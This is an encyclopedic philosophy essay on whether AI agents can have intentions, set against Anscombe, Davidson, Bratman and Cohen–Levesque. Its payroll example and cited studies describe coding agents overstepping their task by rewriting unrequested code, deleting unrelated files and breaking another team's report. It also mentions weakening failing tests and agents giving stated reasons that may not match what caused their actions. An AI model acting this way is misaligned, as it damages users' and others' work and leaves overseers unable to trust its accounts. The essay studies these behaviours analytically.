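# Can an AI system have intentions? Carrying out, adopting and originating goals

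## What the question asks

Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can have intentions is a question in the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between doing something and merely having it happen. Someone who intends to take the early train sets an alarm, packs the night before and turns down a late dinner. Some programs now behave in some of these ways. They write a plan for a task, work through it and change course when a step fails, and their users readily describe them as trying, deciding or wanting. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys philosophers' positions on such descriptions, which range from rejecting them outright, through treating them as a useful fiction, to accepting them as literally true. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because people use the word "intention" for several different things.

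### Intention, intentional action and intentionality

An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, and it guides what a person then thinks and does. An intentional action is something a person does on purpose. Despite its name, intentionality is the property of being *about* something.

*Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, founded the present field. It begins with three uses of the word: the expression of intention for the future, intention in acting, and intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates them with its author's work on the entry. He intends to complete the entry by the end of the month, he is typing with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence, and he is typing these words intentionally. The noun "intention" covers the first two because he is settled on both meeting the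 deadline and writing the sentence, while "intentionally" describes the typing itself. Theories of intention differ over which of the three explains the others.

A person can intend to do something without yet acting on it, as when someone intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book. It also seems possible to do something intentionally without having intended it. In the standard example, an employer pays a man to pump water into the cistern of a house. The man realises that the water contains poison and keeps pumping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the household intentionally, although he intended only to pump the water and did not desire the harm.

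The example depends on a point that Anscombe made central, that an action is intentional only "under a description". Oedipus intentionally strikes a man on the road and unintentionally strikes his father, but, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) points out, there was only one blow. So we can't answer "did he do it on purpose?" without specifying which description of the action we mean.

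Intentionality, the property of being about something, is much broader than intention. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century, and the word goes back to the Latin *tendere*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the underlying picture is of the mind as a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Beliefs, hopes and hatreds all have intentionality, as do sentences and drawings. Intentions have it too, since an intention to catch the early train is about a train. But a belief can be about the same train without settling what the believer will do. Some philosophers add that sentences and maps get their aboutness only from the people who use them, and call this derived intentionality. Proving that a computer's internal states are about a company's payroll would not show that the computer intends to do anything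 to the payroll. The adjective "intentional" adds to the confusion because it goes with both nouns, and in a philosophy paper an "intentional state" is usually just a state with content.

### Direction of fit

On one common account, an intention differs from a belief in what should change when it doesn't match the facts. Suppose a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Both lists say "butter", but the basket contains margarine. The shopper has bought the wrong thing and should go back for butter; it would be absurd for him to change his list to "margarine" instead. But the detective should change his list, because his mistake is in the record.

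Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief, like the detective's list, is supposed to match the world. An intention is like the shopper's list, which the world is supposed to come to match. Any internal state whose function is to shape what a system does, instead of describing how things are, is a directive state. Anscombe, who devised the example, added that the relation between the shopping list and the basket is the same whether the man wrote the list himself or his wife gave it to him, which matters a good deal for machines.

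Direction of fit works better as a picture than as a definition. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) examined the proposal that a belief that something is so tends to disappear when it appears not to be so, while a desire for it tends to persist. They found exceptions among both beliefs and desires. One is a fair-weather football fan who stops wanting her team to win as soon as it starts losing.

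Reading a computer's files will not always reveal what the computer is doing with them. The line "all payroll tests pass" could be an entry in a log or an item on a list of goals. When the tests fail, a computer using the line as a record changes the line, while one using it as a goal changes the code.

### From predicting text to carrying out a task

Most of the systems now under discussion are built on a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The network takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", for example, "be" may get the highest probability. A program picks a token, adds it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in, and repeating this produces a sentence, a letter or a page of code. The network computes the probabilities using a very large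 set of numerical weights. In training, an algorithm adjusts these weights a little at a time so that the network's predictions fit real text more closely.

The first stage, pretraining, often uses trillions of words of text and code. Millière and Buckner call the result a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine. A network at this stage may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Engineers therefore give it instruction training, in which they show it curated examples of requests followed by suitable responses. This makes it far more likely to do what a request describes.

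Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a score. The model produces an attempt, something rates it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can be based on people's rankings of competing answers or, in programming, on an automatic count of the tests the code passes. Many recent models are also trained to write out intermediate steps, a "reasoning trace", before they answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a trace's content and logic can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, even though the trace looks like thinking aloud. So when a model writes "I will first fix the date error", the sentence is a reason to look for a plan but does not establish that there is one.

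We can't tell from any of this what a trained model is capable of. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from "these networks learn by predicting tokens" that "predicting tokens is all they do", which they call the redescription fallacy. Researchers have to study the workings of the finished network separately from its training method.

A model by itself only returns text, so engineers place it inside a loop to get work done. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's software development agent. A surrounding program, the "harness", passes the user's input to the model. The model returns either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names an operation such as opening a file or running a command. The harness carries out the operation and adds the result to the text the model receives next,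 and the cycle repeats. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the harness manages what that text includes. Many systems also keep notes in files as a memory.

The industry calls the whole system an AI agent. This is an engineering term, and it is still an open question whether such a system is an agent in the philosophical sense, meaning something that acts rather than merely producing effects.

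### A payroll program and a date library

In a hypothetical case, a user tells a coding agent to get a payroll program to pass its tests, which are small programs that check whether it gives the right results. The agent drafts a plan, edits several files and runs the tests until they pass. Along the way it rewrites a date library, a shared piece of code for calculating with dates, which the user never mentioned. Another team's report relies on the old version and stops working. The verbs "drafts", "edits" and "rewrites" describe only the system's output, so they don't settle whether it did any of this on purpose.

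In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests and found that they sometimes deleted unrelated files or rewrote configuration that the user had not mentioned. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overreached when the prompt spelled out what it was authorised to do, but the rate rose to 17.1 per cent when the researchers removed that statement from otherwise matching scenarios. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real working sessions, describes agents that treat a narrow task as permission to add infrastructure nobody requested, or a request for an explanation as permission to change the code. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) bases its marking scheme on the difference between asking about code and asking for a change. Under its rules, "how would you add the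 retry logic?" is a question, "could you add the retry logic?" is a request, and an agent that responds to "why is this slow?" by rewriting the function has gone too far.

Sometimes the record shows where the extra work came from. *Adversarial Review* (2026) reports on a system in which a reviewer and a critic, both played by language models, comment on a main agent's proposals. The task was to add one option to a table-writing function in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. A single model working without the commentary wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. The system with the reviewer and critic wrote a 32-line patch that also removed an existing variable and added a new method, and it failed. During planning, the reviewer had asked what would happen if a user called that method separately. The critic did not reject the point as outside the task, and the main agent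 then built the method.

These studies compare what an agent did with what somebody asked for. They measure files and requests, so the results would be the same whether or not anything in the system counts as an intention, even though the word "overeager" describes a state of mind.

### Whether it intends, and whose goal it is

The payroll case contains at least two candidate goals, passing the tests and rewriting the date library, and a system can relate to a goal in different ways. Execution is carrying out a goal that someone or something else has set, as the agent does when it edits files until the user's tests pass. Adoption is taking on a goal as one's own, so that it guides one's further planning. The agent would have adopted the user's goal if it had come to use passing the tests as its own basis for choosing some further steps and ruling out others. Origination is being the source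 of a goal, in whatever sense a given theory gives to "source". The agent would have originated a goal if the aim of rewriting the date library began with the agent and not with the user, the designers or the training.

The agent could have rewritten the library unasked without originating anything. If two of the tests were failing because of an error in the library, the rewrite was a subgoal, a goal pursued as a means to another, and it served the user's purpose, however clumsily. If the tests would have passed without the rewrite, it could have been a final goal, one pursued for itself, or just a habit left over from training on code by programmers who tidy up as they go. Running the tests again with the old library would rule out some of these explanations, but not all.

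The broken report raises the question of descriptions again. Suppose the agent can act intentionally, which is disputed. If it had searched the files before the rewrite, and the results had listed the report among the programs that depend on the library, its position would be close to that of the man at the pump. If no such result had entered the loop, it would be more like Oedipus, having rewritten the library on purpose but broken the report without meaning to.

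Whether an agent intends anything is a separate question from whose goal it is pursuing. An accountant who prepares a tax return because her manager told her to fully intends to prepare it, though the goal came from the manager. So the fact that a user typed the instruction does not by itself show that the agent has no intention of carrying it out. The absence of an instruction does not show that an agent has an intention, either. A plant turns towards the window although nobody told it to, and few people would say it intends to reach the light. A user who looks at the rewritten library and asks "did it mean to do that?" may want to know whether the system was settled on the rewrite, or whether the aim was the system's own or came from other people's instructions and training data.

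## Acting for a reason and knowing what one is doing

A programmer who rewrites a date library on purpose can usually say why she did it, and she knew what she was doing while she did it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson based his theory of intentional action on the agent's reason. Anscombe gave the agent's knowledge a much larger role than he did. They agree on whether most human actions are intentional, but a machine might satisfy Davidson's conditions without satisfying Anscombe's.

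### Reasons as causes

Davidson argues in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the opening paper of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), that a reason for acting has two parts. One is a "pro attitude", a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, such as a desire, a moral view, a sense of duty or a passing whim. A man could have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, he wrote, without ever believing it worth doing. The other part is a belief that the action is of the favoured kind. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it. This pair of attitudes "rationalises" the action, meaning that it shows what counted in favour of the action from her point of view, even if the reason was not a good one.

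A reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, a person who flips a switch because she wants light also alerts a prowler that someone is home. These are two descriptions of one action, and her wish for light explains why she flipped the switch but not why she alerted the prowler.

Philosophers disagreed about what it means to act "because" of a reason. Suppose a man wants to lose weight, believes that exercise would help, and exercises. He might still be exercising only to spend time with a friend at the gym. Losing weight would then be a reason for him to exercise, but not the reason he does. Davidson argued that the reason he acts for is the one that causes him to act.

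Many philosophers in 1963 thought that reasons could not be causes. Some, influenced by Wittgenstein, held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern, as when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn. Davidson replied that a driver could have a reason to signal but raise his arm for some other reason, so the pattern doesn't tell us which reason he acted on. Others objected that causes need laws, and that no strict law connects wanting to signal with raising an arm. Davidson agreed that there is no such law but thought reasons could be causes without one. A hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* can cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune* even though no law connects events reported on those pages. Some law covers the two events, but it describes them in other terms, and for human actions those terms might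 be neurological, chemical or physical. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, credits Davidson with making the causal view so dominant that many people now regard it as obvious.

His point about laws also answers the common argument that a language model can't act for reasons because its output is only arithmetic on weights. A full physical description of the programmer's brain wouldn't show that she had no reason for rewriting the library, and by the same logic, a full description of the arithmetic wouldn't show that a model had no reason for its output. This leaves open whether anything in the model counts as a belief or a pro attitude.

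### The climber

Acting intentionally takes more than having the right attitudes cause the right movement. Davidson described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slacken and the other man falls. His desire and belief rationalise letting go and caused it, but he did not let go intentionally.

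Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also happen outside the agent. In a case Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about roughly as the agent had reasoned it would, so this killing would not be intentional because the gunman's reasoning did not include the pigs. The climber's case is harder because the deviation occurs between his wanting and his moving. Even if we require that his desire and belief first make him want to loosen his hold, we still have to ask how that want moved his hands. Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action, so his definition says only that an action is intentional when a pro attitude and a belief that rationalise it also cause it "in the right way".

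Luca Ferrero's survey of how these views developed, a chapter in a companion to Davidson's work, reports that many philosophers think the causal theory fails unless someone can define "the right way" in purely causal terms. Davidson did not seem worried, since he never expected to reduce rationality to causation. His position is reasonable for people, because we can compare the climber with countless ordinary cases of human action and see that he is an exception. We have no agreed stock of ordinary cases for AI agents.

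A deviant chain might also occur in a coding agent. Suppose the payroll agent has something that amounts to wanting the tests to pass, and something that amounts to believing that repairing the date library would make them pass. It writes so much about the library's faults that the harness, to save space, cuts the start of the conversation, including the user's request. The model's input now contains only several pages about a badly written library, and it produces a new version, as it might for anyone who pasted in such code. The goal and the belief caused the rewrite, and the rewrite serves the goal, but as with the slackening of the climber's hands, they did not cause it in the way that acting for a reason requires.

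### Intending without acting

In 1963 Davidson held that to ascribe an intention to someone is to redescribe their action, not to report a state of mind. To say that James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother was just to redescribe his going to church in terms of his reason for it. But a person can intend to build a squirrel house and never start, which leaves no action to redescribe. In "Intending" (1978) Davidson accepted that such a person is in a distinct state, and he thought that the same state is present in ordinary action. Someone writing the word "action" already intends, while writing the "a", to go on to the "c".

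Davidson argued that this state cannot be a desire, because people can have conflicting desires without contradicting themselves. If wanting something sweet were the judgement that eating anything sweet is desirable, and fearing poison were the judgement that eating anything poisonous is undesirable, a person looking at a poisonous sweet would have to judge that eating it is both desirable and undesirable, which is a contradiction. So a desire must correspond to a weaker judgement, that eating the thing is desirable *in so far as* it is sweet. Davidson calls this a prima facie judgement. Someone who forms an intention drops the qualification and judges that the action is desirable. He calls this an all-out judgement, and in his later view an intention for the future is a judgement of this kind.

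This helped him explain weakness of will. A student may go out even though she judges that, all things considered, she should stay in and work. As Ferrero explains, this judgement is still conditional on the things she considered. Her all-out judgement is a further step, and it favours going out.

On Davidson's account, someone can judge all-out in favour of a future action that could still go badly, because the judgement rests on what they expect to happen. In his example, a man intends to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow. He won't eat it if he isn't hungry, but he expects to be hungry. He forms the intention against the background of that expectation, so he doesn't have to include hunger as a condition.

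A coding agent might write in its reasoning trace that a repair to the library would fix two tests, that other programs share the library and that changing it is therefore risky. These statements correspond to prima facie judgements, and a model can produce any number of them without having settled on what to do. A line such as "I'll fix the library" might express an all-out judgement. Its absence would be little evidence that no such judgement was made, because Davidson allowed that when someone acts at once, the action itself may be the judgement.

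### The question "Why?"

Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason for acting. Someone who replies "to get some light" gives a reason, and someone who replies "no particular reason" still accepts that the question was fair to ask. Someone who replies "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question. If a pianist has no idea that her neighbours can hear her, "why are you playing?" applies to her, but "why are you keeping us awake?" does not.

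The same question separates intentions from predictions, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose a man says "I'm going to be late". If we ask why and he answers that the trains are on strike, he has given evidence for a prediction, but if he answers "to annoy my brother", he has expressed an intention.

Anscombe's main example is the man at the pump, whom Millgram treats as the template for her whole book. In one version, the man is knowingly taking part in a plot to poison the people in a house. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, the answer is that he is working the pump. He works the pump to fill the cistern, and he fills the cistern to poison the household. Anscombe labels these four descriptions A to D. Each description after the first gives an intention with which he does the things before it, so poisoning the household is his intention in filling the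 cistern, in pumping and in moving his arm. The series runs from means to ends, and it can be true of him even if he never recited it to himself. He may also be tapping out a rhythm with the handle, which is another true description of what he is doing but has no place in this order.

In another version, the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe did not count this reply among the answers that mark an action as intentional. It explains why he pumped, but it gives no purpose for the poisoning, which he knew about and can still be blamed for.

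### Practical knowledge and the carbon copies

A woman opening a window doesn't have to watch her hands to know that she is opening it. Anscombe called this practical knowledge, an agent's knowledge of what she is doing that does not rest on observing herself. Anscombe introduced the shopper and the detective to explain it. An agent's knowledge of her own action is supposed to be like the shopper's list, so if the action doesn't match the knowledge, the mistake is in what she did. In Anscombe's view, this knowledge also helps make the action what it is, because it supplies the descriptions under which the agent is carrying out an intention.

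Davidson objected with the example of a man making carbon copies. The man presses hard as he writes, to make ten legible copies, but he doubts that the lowest ones are coming through. If they are, he is certainly making ten copies intentionally, yet he doesn't know that he is. One reply is that he intends only to *try* to make ten copies. Davidson thought instead that the man is trying to make ten copies because that is what he intends to do.

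A better reply is that Anscombe never made the claim the example refutes. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, distinguishes knowing one's action under every description under which it is intentional from knowing it under at least one of them. The man with the carbon paper has only the second kind of knowledge, since he knows that he is writing and pressing hard. Anscombe accepted that people often fail to get what they are ultimately after, but thought they must rarely be wrong about the more immediate descriptions of what they are doing. In an earlier essay, directly after the carbon copies example, Davidson says that an agent must know what he is doing under some description. Hunter concludes that Anscombe and Davidson were much closer in their views than most readers have thought.

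This answers the objection, but it means that the knowledge requirement explains less. The man's knowledge that he is pressing hard doesn't explain why he makes the copies intentionally and wears down his pen unintentionally. To explain that, we have to mention his reason for pressing hard.

Practical knowledge is more useful in the climber's case. Hunter points out that the climber has none, because he did not know he was letting go in the way the woman knows she is opening the window. Anyone who requires such knowledge can exclude the climber without defining the right kind of causal chain. Hunter finds it puzzling that Davidson never adopted this solution, and suggests that he may have thought the agent's awareness was identical with the action, in which case the same reasons would cause both.

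### Does intending to do something mean believing that one will?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about intentions for the future. In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark imagines someone who is about to open a door and has no idea that there is a cat behind it. She may be going to let the cat out, but she doesn't intend to. This suggests that a person can't intend to do something without believing that she will do it.

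Paul Grice thought that, strictly speaking, a person intends to do only what he is sure he will do. In a dialogue that Davidson quotes, a man baffles his friend by saying that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday and then adding that he may be in prison by Tuesday evening. Grice concluded that the man should have said "I intend to go if I'm not in prison". Davidson thought that the man had spoken accurately but misleadingly. If he had to add a condition for everything that might stop him, he would never finish. Davidson's main argument was that reasons for intending to do something are usually not reasons for believing that one will do it. For example, a sailor who sees a squall coming has a reason to reef the mainsail, but the squall by itself is not evidence that he will reef it.

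Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, defends the opposite view, which he first developed with Berislav Marušić: an intention just is a belief that one will do something, reached by practical reasoning. If someone asks whether I will speak at a conference in February, I think about the topic, the journey and my family, and don't consult statistics on my past attendance. My answer, "I'll be there", expresses both a belief and an intention. I then book a hotel, which would be odd if I didn't believe I was going. Schwenkler deals with doubt by adding unspoken conditions, so that I believe I'll speak if the airlines are flying and no child of mine is ill, though Davidson thought such a list could never be completed.

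Clark takes a position in between, that intending requires the belief but is distinct from it. He compares this to a planet, which must have a star to orbit even though the star is not part of it. He uses Sarah Paul's example of Anna, who decides to end a love affair and believes that she will, but whose feelings against ending it are so strong that she was never going to do it. In Clark's view, she has the belief without the intention. Others, including Michael Bratman, reject the requirement. A forgetful man can intend to stop at the bookshop on his way home without believing that he will remember.

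The forgetful man seems a good reason not to make belief a strict condition of intending. Anna's case matters more for machines, because it suggests that even a sincere and confident "I will" can fail to match what the speaker is really set on doing. A model that writes "I will now run the tests" may be forecasting its own output, just as it could forecast the next line in somebody else's log. Not even Schwenkler would call such a forecast an intention. He says that his own belief that he will forget the bookshop is not an intention if he bases it on his record of forgetting things. Experiments on whether models can recognise output they had intended to produce bear on the difference between forecasting and intending.

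### The library rewrite on Davidson's terms

On Davidson's account, the payroll agent rewrote the date library intentionally only if it had a pro attitude towards something, such as getting the tests to pass, and believed that rewriting the library would achieve it. The attitude and belief together must also have caused the rewrite in the right way.

Berkich argues in *Machine Intentions* (2018) that nothing in Davidson's conditions excludes a machine. He is responding to Lynne Rudder Baker, who held that forming an intention requires a first-person perspective, which computers lack. Davidson's conditions do not mention such a perspective. They do require the agent to believe that by doing one thing *it* will bring about another, but Berkich thinks this requires a system only to represent itself, which is less than self-consciousness. He adds that a caveman who had to think "I shall climb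 this tree" before climbing it would lose time he needed to escape a sabre-toothed tiger. Davidson himself would have been harder to persuade because, as Berkich notes, he denied that even animals have beliefs.

We could test part of this by experiment. Suppose the test log in the original run traced two failures to the library. We give copies of the agent the same task with one change: the log now places the error in the payroll program. If these copies leave the library alone, then the location given in the log affects whether the agent rewrites the library. If they rewrite it anyway, the failing tests were probably not the reason. We could also ask other copies only to describe the failures. An agent that rewrites the library even then is more likely to be following a habit from its training. These results would show what the rewrite depends on, but not that the states involved deserve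 to be called a belief and a pro attitude, and they might miss a deviant chain like the one with the shortened conversation.

If no mention of the report entered the loop, the agent broke it unknowingly, just as the person at the switch alerted the prowler. But if a search had listed the report as depending on the library, Davidson's theory doesn't make clear whether the agent broke it intentionally. Ferrero illustrates this gap with an electrician who flips a switch to test a circuit, knowing that the room will light up but not caring whether it does. Davidson never says whether she lights the room intentionally.

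### The library rewrite on Anscombe's terms

Anscombe would ask whether the question "why are you rewriting the library?" applies to the agent. The descriptions of its action fit her order: it is changing characters in a file, thereby correcting the leap-year rule, thereby rewriting the library, thereby getting the tests to pass. Breaking the report is not part of this series. Even if the agent had read about the report beforehand, it would be like the man who was only doing his job, and the breakage would not be intentional on her account.

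The harder requirement is practical knowledge. An agent that knew what it was doing only from the results the harness sends back would be in the detective's position toward its own work. But the model writes the tool call, which specifies the change to the file, before any result comes back. If the harness then reports that the edit failed and the agent tries again, the agent is treating the mismatch as a mistake in what it did, as the shopper does. That is some evidence that the call works like a shopping list, but it doesn't show that the agent knows what it is doing. A thermostat also turns on the heating when the room is too cold, instead of lowering its setting, but it doesn't know that it is heating the room.

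### When the reason comes afterwards

Suppose the user asks the next morning why the agent rewrote the library, and it replies that two tests were failing on leap years. The delay alone doesn't count against this answer, because people can usually say why they did something the day before without looking for evidence.

An agent's stated reason can also be wrong. Davidson imagines a person who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely name the first motive when the second one caused the act. So for Davidson, the agent's reply is a claim about what caused the rewrite. If copies of the agent rewrite the library even when no leap-year test is failing, the reply is probably false, however sensible it sounds. Writing the reason down beforehand would help only a little, because Millière and Buckner's evidence about reasoning traces suggests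 that the steps a model writes out may not be the ones that lead to its answer.

For Anscombe, the reply should also express something the agent knew in acting. A language model answering the next morning works from the transcript. If a second model that had no part in the job reads the same transcript and gives the same answer, that answer need not be more than an inference from the transcript. But when the first model processes the same text with the same weights, it goes through essentially the same internal states as when it wrote the edit, and its answer can in principle draw on them. The model loses much of this advantage if the harness replaced the transcript with a summary overnight.

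Researchers would therefore learn more by asking both models about a case where the transcript does not reveal the reason. They could train the first model to prefer a certain style of code, remove every mention of the preference from the transcript, and ask each model why the library changed. If only the first could name the preference, its answer would have drawn on more than the transcript. That would be closer to practical knowledge, but the model might still be inferring its reason from general facts about itself.

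A good answer afterward cannot make the rewrite intentional. Anscombe thought that the man at the pump could not determine his intentions just by saying what they were. What he did limits what he can truthfully say about why he did it. If the payroll agent says that it was only fixing the leap-year tests, but it also renamed a dozen functions that no test uses, the user has good reason to doubt its answer.

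## Intention as a plan the agent is committed to

Davidson and Anscombe worked mainly from actions already under way. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), began with people who have decided to do something later, and he treated their intentions as parts of plans. In his view, planning is useful because people have limited time to think. Someone who decides on Monday to take Thursday's early train doesn't have to reconsider on Tuesday and Wednesday, and other people can make arrangements around her. Programs also have limited time to work out how to act sensibly in a changing world, and within a few years computer scientists had turned Bratman's theory into a logic and working software.

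### What an intention adds to a desire

Davidson had come to accept that an intention is not a desire. Bratman explained the difference by the role intentions play in planning. A woman can reasonably want to catch the number 3 bus at ten past three and also want to stay in a café until quarter past. But if she *intends* to do both, knowing the times, she is being irrational, as Brozzo points out in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present* (2021). An intention also ends deliberation. While she merely wants to catch the bus, that desire competes with her other desires. Once she intends to catch it, she stops weighing it against them and gets ready to leave.

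The difference is clearest when two options are equally good. Suppose she wants a certain novel, two bookshops she likes equally stock it, and she has time to visit only one. She picks the shop by the station. Her opinion of the shops and her desire for the novel haven't changed, but on Bratman's theory she has gained an intention, so she now checks when the station shop closes and ignores the other one.

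A critic could reply that she has only acquired another desire, or a belief about where she will go. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, notes that some philosophers think intentions consist of beliefs and desires, but he thinks the dispute hardly matters for artificial agents. A desire competes for the agent's attention, while an intention restricts which options the agent considers, so a designer has to treat them differently whatever they consist of. If he is right, we can't deny that a machine has intentions merely because we have found the simpler states that make them up.

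### Partial plans and the norms that govern them

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) argued that plans suited to an agent with limited time and knowledge are partial. A lecturer may plan to teach in the morning, pick up a book on the way back, attend a meeting and later fetch her child from school, without deciding what to do right after the meeting. She may also have decided to buy the book without choosing a route or a credit card. Her plans form a hierarchy because, as she settles these details, they become means to the ends of the larger plan.

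In a hierarchy of this kind, an agent can keep an end after the chosen means fails. Brozzo imagines someone who intends to go to a concert and settles on going by horse-drawn carriage. If the carriage doesn't turn up, he takes a taxi. His friend intends to go by carriage or not at all, so she stays at home. The two would have behaved in exactly the same way until the carriage failed to turn up.

According to Bratman and his colleagues, a rational agent's plans should be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, so that the agent can carry them all out together if those beliefs are true. Leaving details open makes conflicts less likely. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan to buy the book, since the agent could pay by card.

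An odd consequence of the demand for consistency is that an agent can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. Bratman's example in *Two Faces of Intention* is an ambidextrous man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. He hits the first through skill, just as he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. But he was trying to hit the second in the same way, so if he intended to hit the first, he must also have intended to hit the second, and his intentions would then conflict with what he knows. Since his strategy is sensible, Bratman concluded that he intended to hit neither. Similarly, a coding agent that starts work on two rival repairs, with a note in front of it that the project can accept only one, might finish one intentionally without having intended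 to finish that one.

Plans should also be means-end coherent, so an agent has to fill in the steps it believes necessary before it is too late to take them. Someone who intends to read a certain book today has a specific problem to solve, such as whether to get it from a library or a bookshop, rather than the vague question of what to do with the afternoon. An agent can also satisfy the norm by giving up the end. Suppose a coding agent believes that the only way to make the tests pass is to weaken the two that fail. It would be incoherent to keep the goal while ruling out weakening the tests, but the agent could coherently either weaken them or drop the goal and tell the user why.

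Philosophers disagree about what explains this norm. If intending an end always gave a person a reason to take the means, a man who foolishly resolved to rob a bank would acquire a reason to buy a mask. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, discusses this "bootstrapping" objection and the obvious reply that the reasons for the means come directly from the reasons for the end, not from the intention. He argues that this reply fails when several options are equally acceptable. In the bookshop case, the woman's desire for the novel gives her as good a reason to walk to one shop as to the other. Yet once she has chosen the shop by the station, something has gone wrong if she sets off for the other without changing her mind.

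Bratman's remaining norm is stability. A plan saves no thinking if the agent keeps reconsidering it, so the agent should be reluctant, but not unwilling, to reconsider it. In Cariani's example, you have booked a trip to New York to see a musical when one of your favourite artists announces a concert near home. It may be reasonable to reconsider the trip, and you may still decide to go. Cariani therefore separates reconsidering an intention from revising it.

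### The two bombers

Bratman used an example of two wartime airmen, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, to distinguish what a person intends from what he merely expects. Both men want to weaken the enemy by dropping bombs. The terror bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in order to terrorise the population. The strategic bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also kill the children in the school next to it. He has worried a lot about this but has decided that the benefit of destroying the plant outweighs their deaths. Both men expect the children to die, but it seems that only the terror bomber intends to kill them.

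The two bombers differ in how the children's deaths figure in their planning. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to know when they will be in class and which bombs will destroy the building. The strategic bomber does not have to solve this problem. The terror bomber's intention also limits what else he can plan. In one of Bratman's examples, he considers a troop movement that would be useful in itself but would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. He must reject the movement or give up his plan, whereas the strategic bomber can order it and be glad of the evacuation. The terror bomber also keeps track of whether he is succeeding. If the children move to another building, he changes his target, and if they survive, he may fly again. The strategic bomber makes no such adjustments, because his mission is complete once the plant is destroyed.

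Some moral philosophers think this difference can make one raid permissible and the other not, a view called the principle of double effect. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, objects that the story leaves out too much, including the two men's psychologies, to support that moral conclusion. Bratman was more interested in the psychology than in the moral principle, but Di Nucci's objection is still a useful warning when applying the case to a machine, because a log showing where the bombs fell, and that the pilot expected the deaths, would be consistent with either man's intentions.

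We could look for the same three signs in the payroll agent, assuming it had learned from a search that another team's report relied on the date library. If the other team copied the old library before the rewrite to keep the report working, an agent that intended to break the report would have more work to do, while one that only foresaw the breakage could carry on as before. Bratman's theory, like Davidson's, doesn't settle whether an agent that only foresees the breakage breaks the report *intentionally*, but it gives us a way to find out whether the breakage was part of the plan. Computer scientists have since tried to capture the same distinction with causal definitions of intention.

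### A goal that persists

In 1990 two computer scientists, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, gave Bratman's idea a logical form. They started with a "persistent goal". An agent has *p* as a persistent goal when it wants *p* to be true later, believes that *p* is not true now, and will not drop the goal before it believes either that *p* has come true or that it never will. In symbols:

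PGOAL(*p*) = GOAL(LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(*p*) ∨ BEL(□¬*p*), ¬GOAL(LATER *p*)]

GOAL and BEL stand for what the agent wants and believes, □¬*p* means that *p* is false from now on, and BEFORE[A, B] means that A comes before B. In their system, intending an action means having a persistent goal both to have done it and to have believed, just beforehand, that one was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If a man who intends to wake his neighbours does so by accidentally dropping a tray, he has not yet done what he intended.

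An agent with such a goal would be something of a fanatic, since it couldn't give up the goal merely because it had lost its point. Cohen and Levesque therefore also allowed an agent to hold a goal relative to some further belief or goal, and to drop it when that lapses. For example, I might intend to buy milk only because I believe guests are coming, and I can drop that intention if they cancel.

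Their definition was also meant to handle the bombers' problem, which computer scientists usually discuss with a milder example. In lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) point out that a person can intend to go to the dentist and believe that it will hurt without intending to be in pain. This is hard to explain in Cohen and Levesque's logic, where an agent's goals are whatever is true in all the futures it has chosen, and it can choose only futures that it believes possible. If a patient chooses to have a filling and believes that every filling hurts, all the futures he has chosen include pain, so pain is one of his goals.

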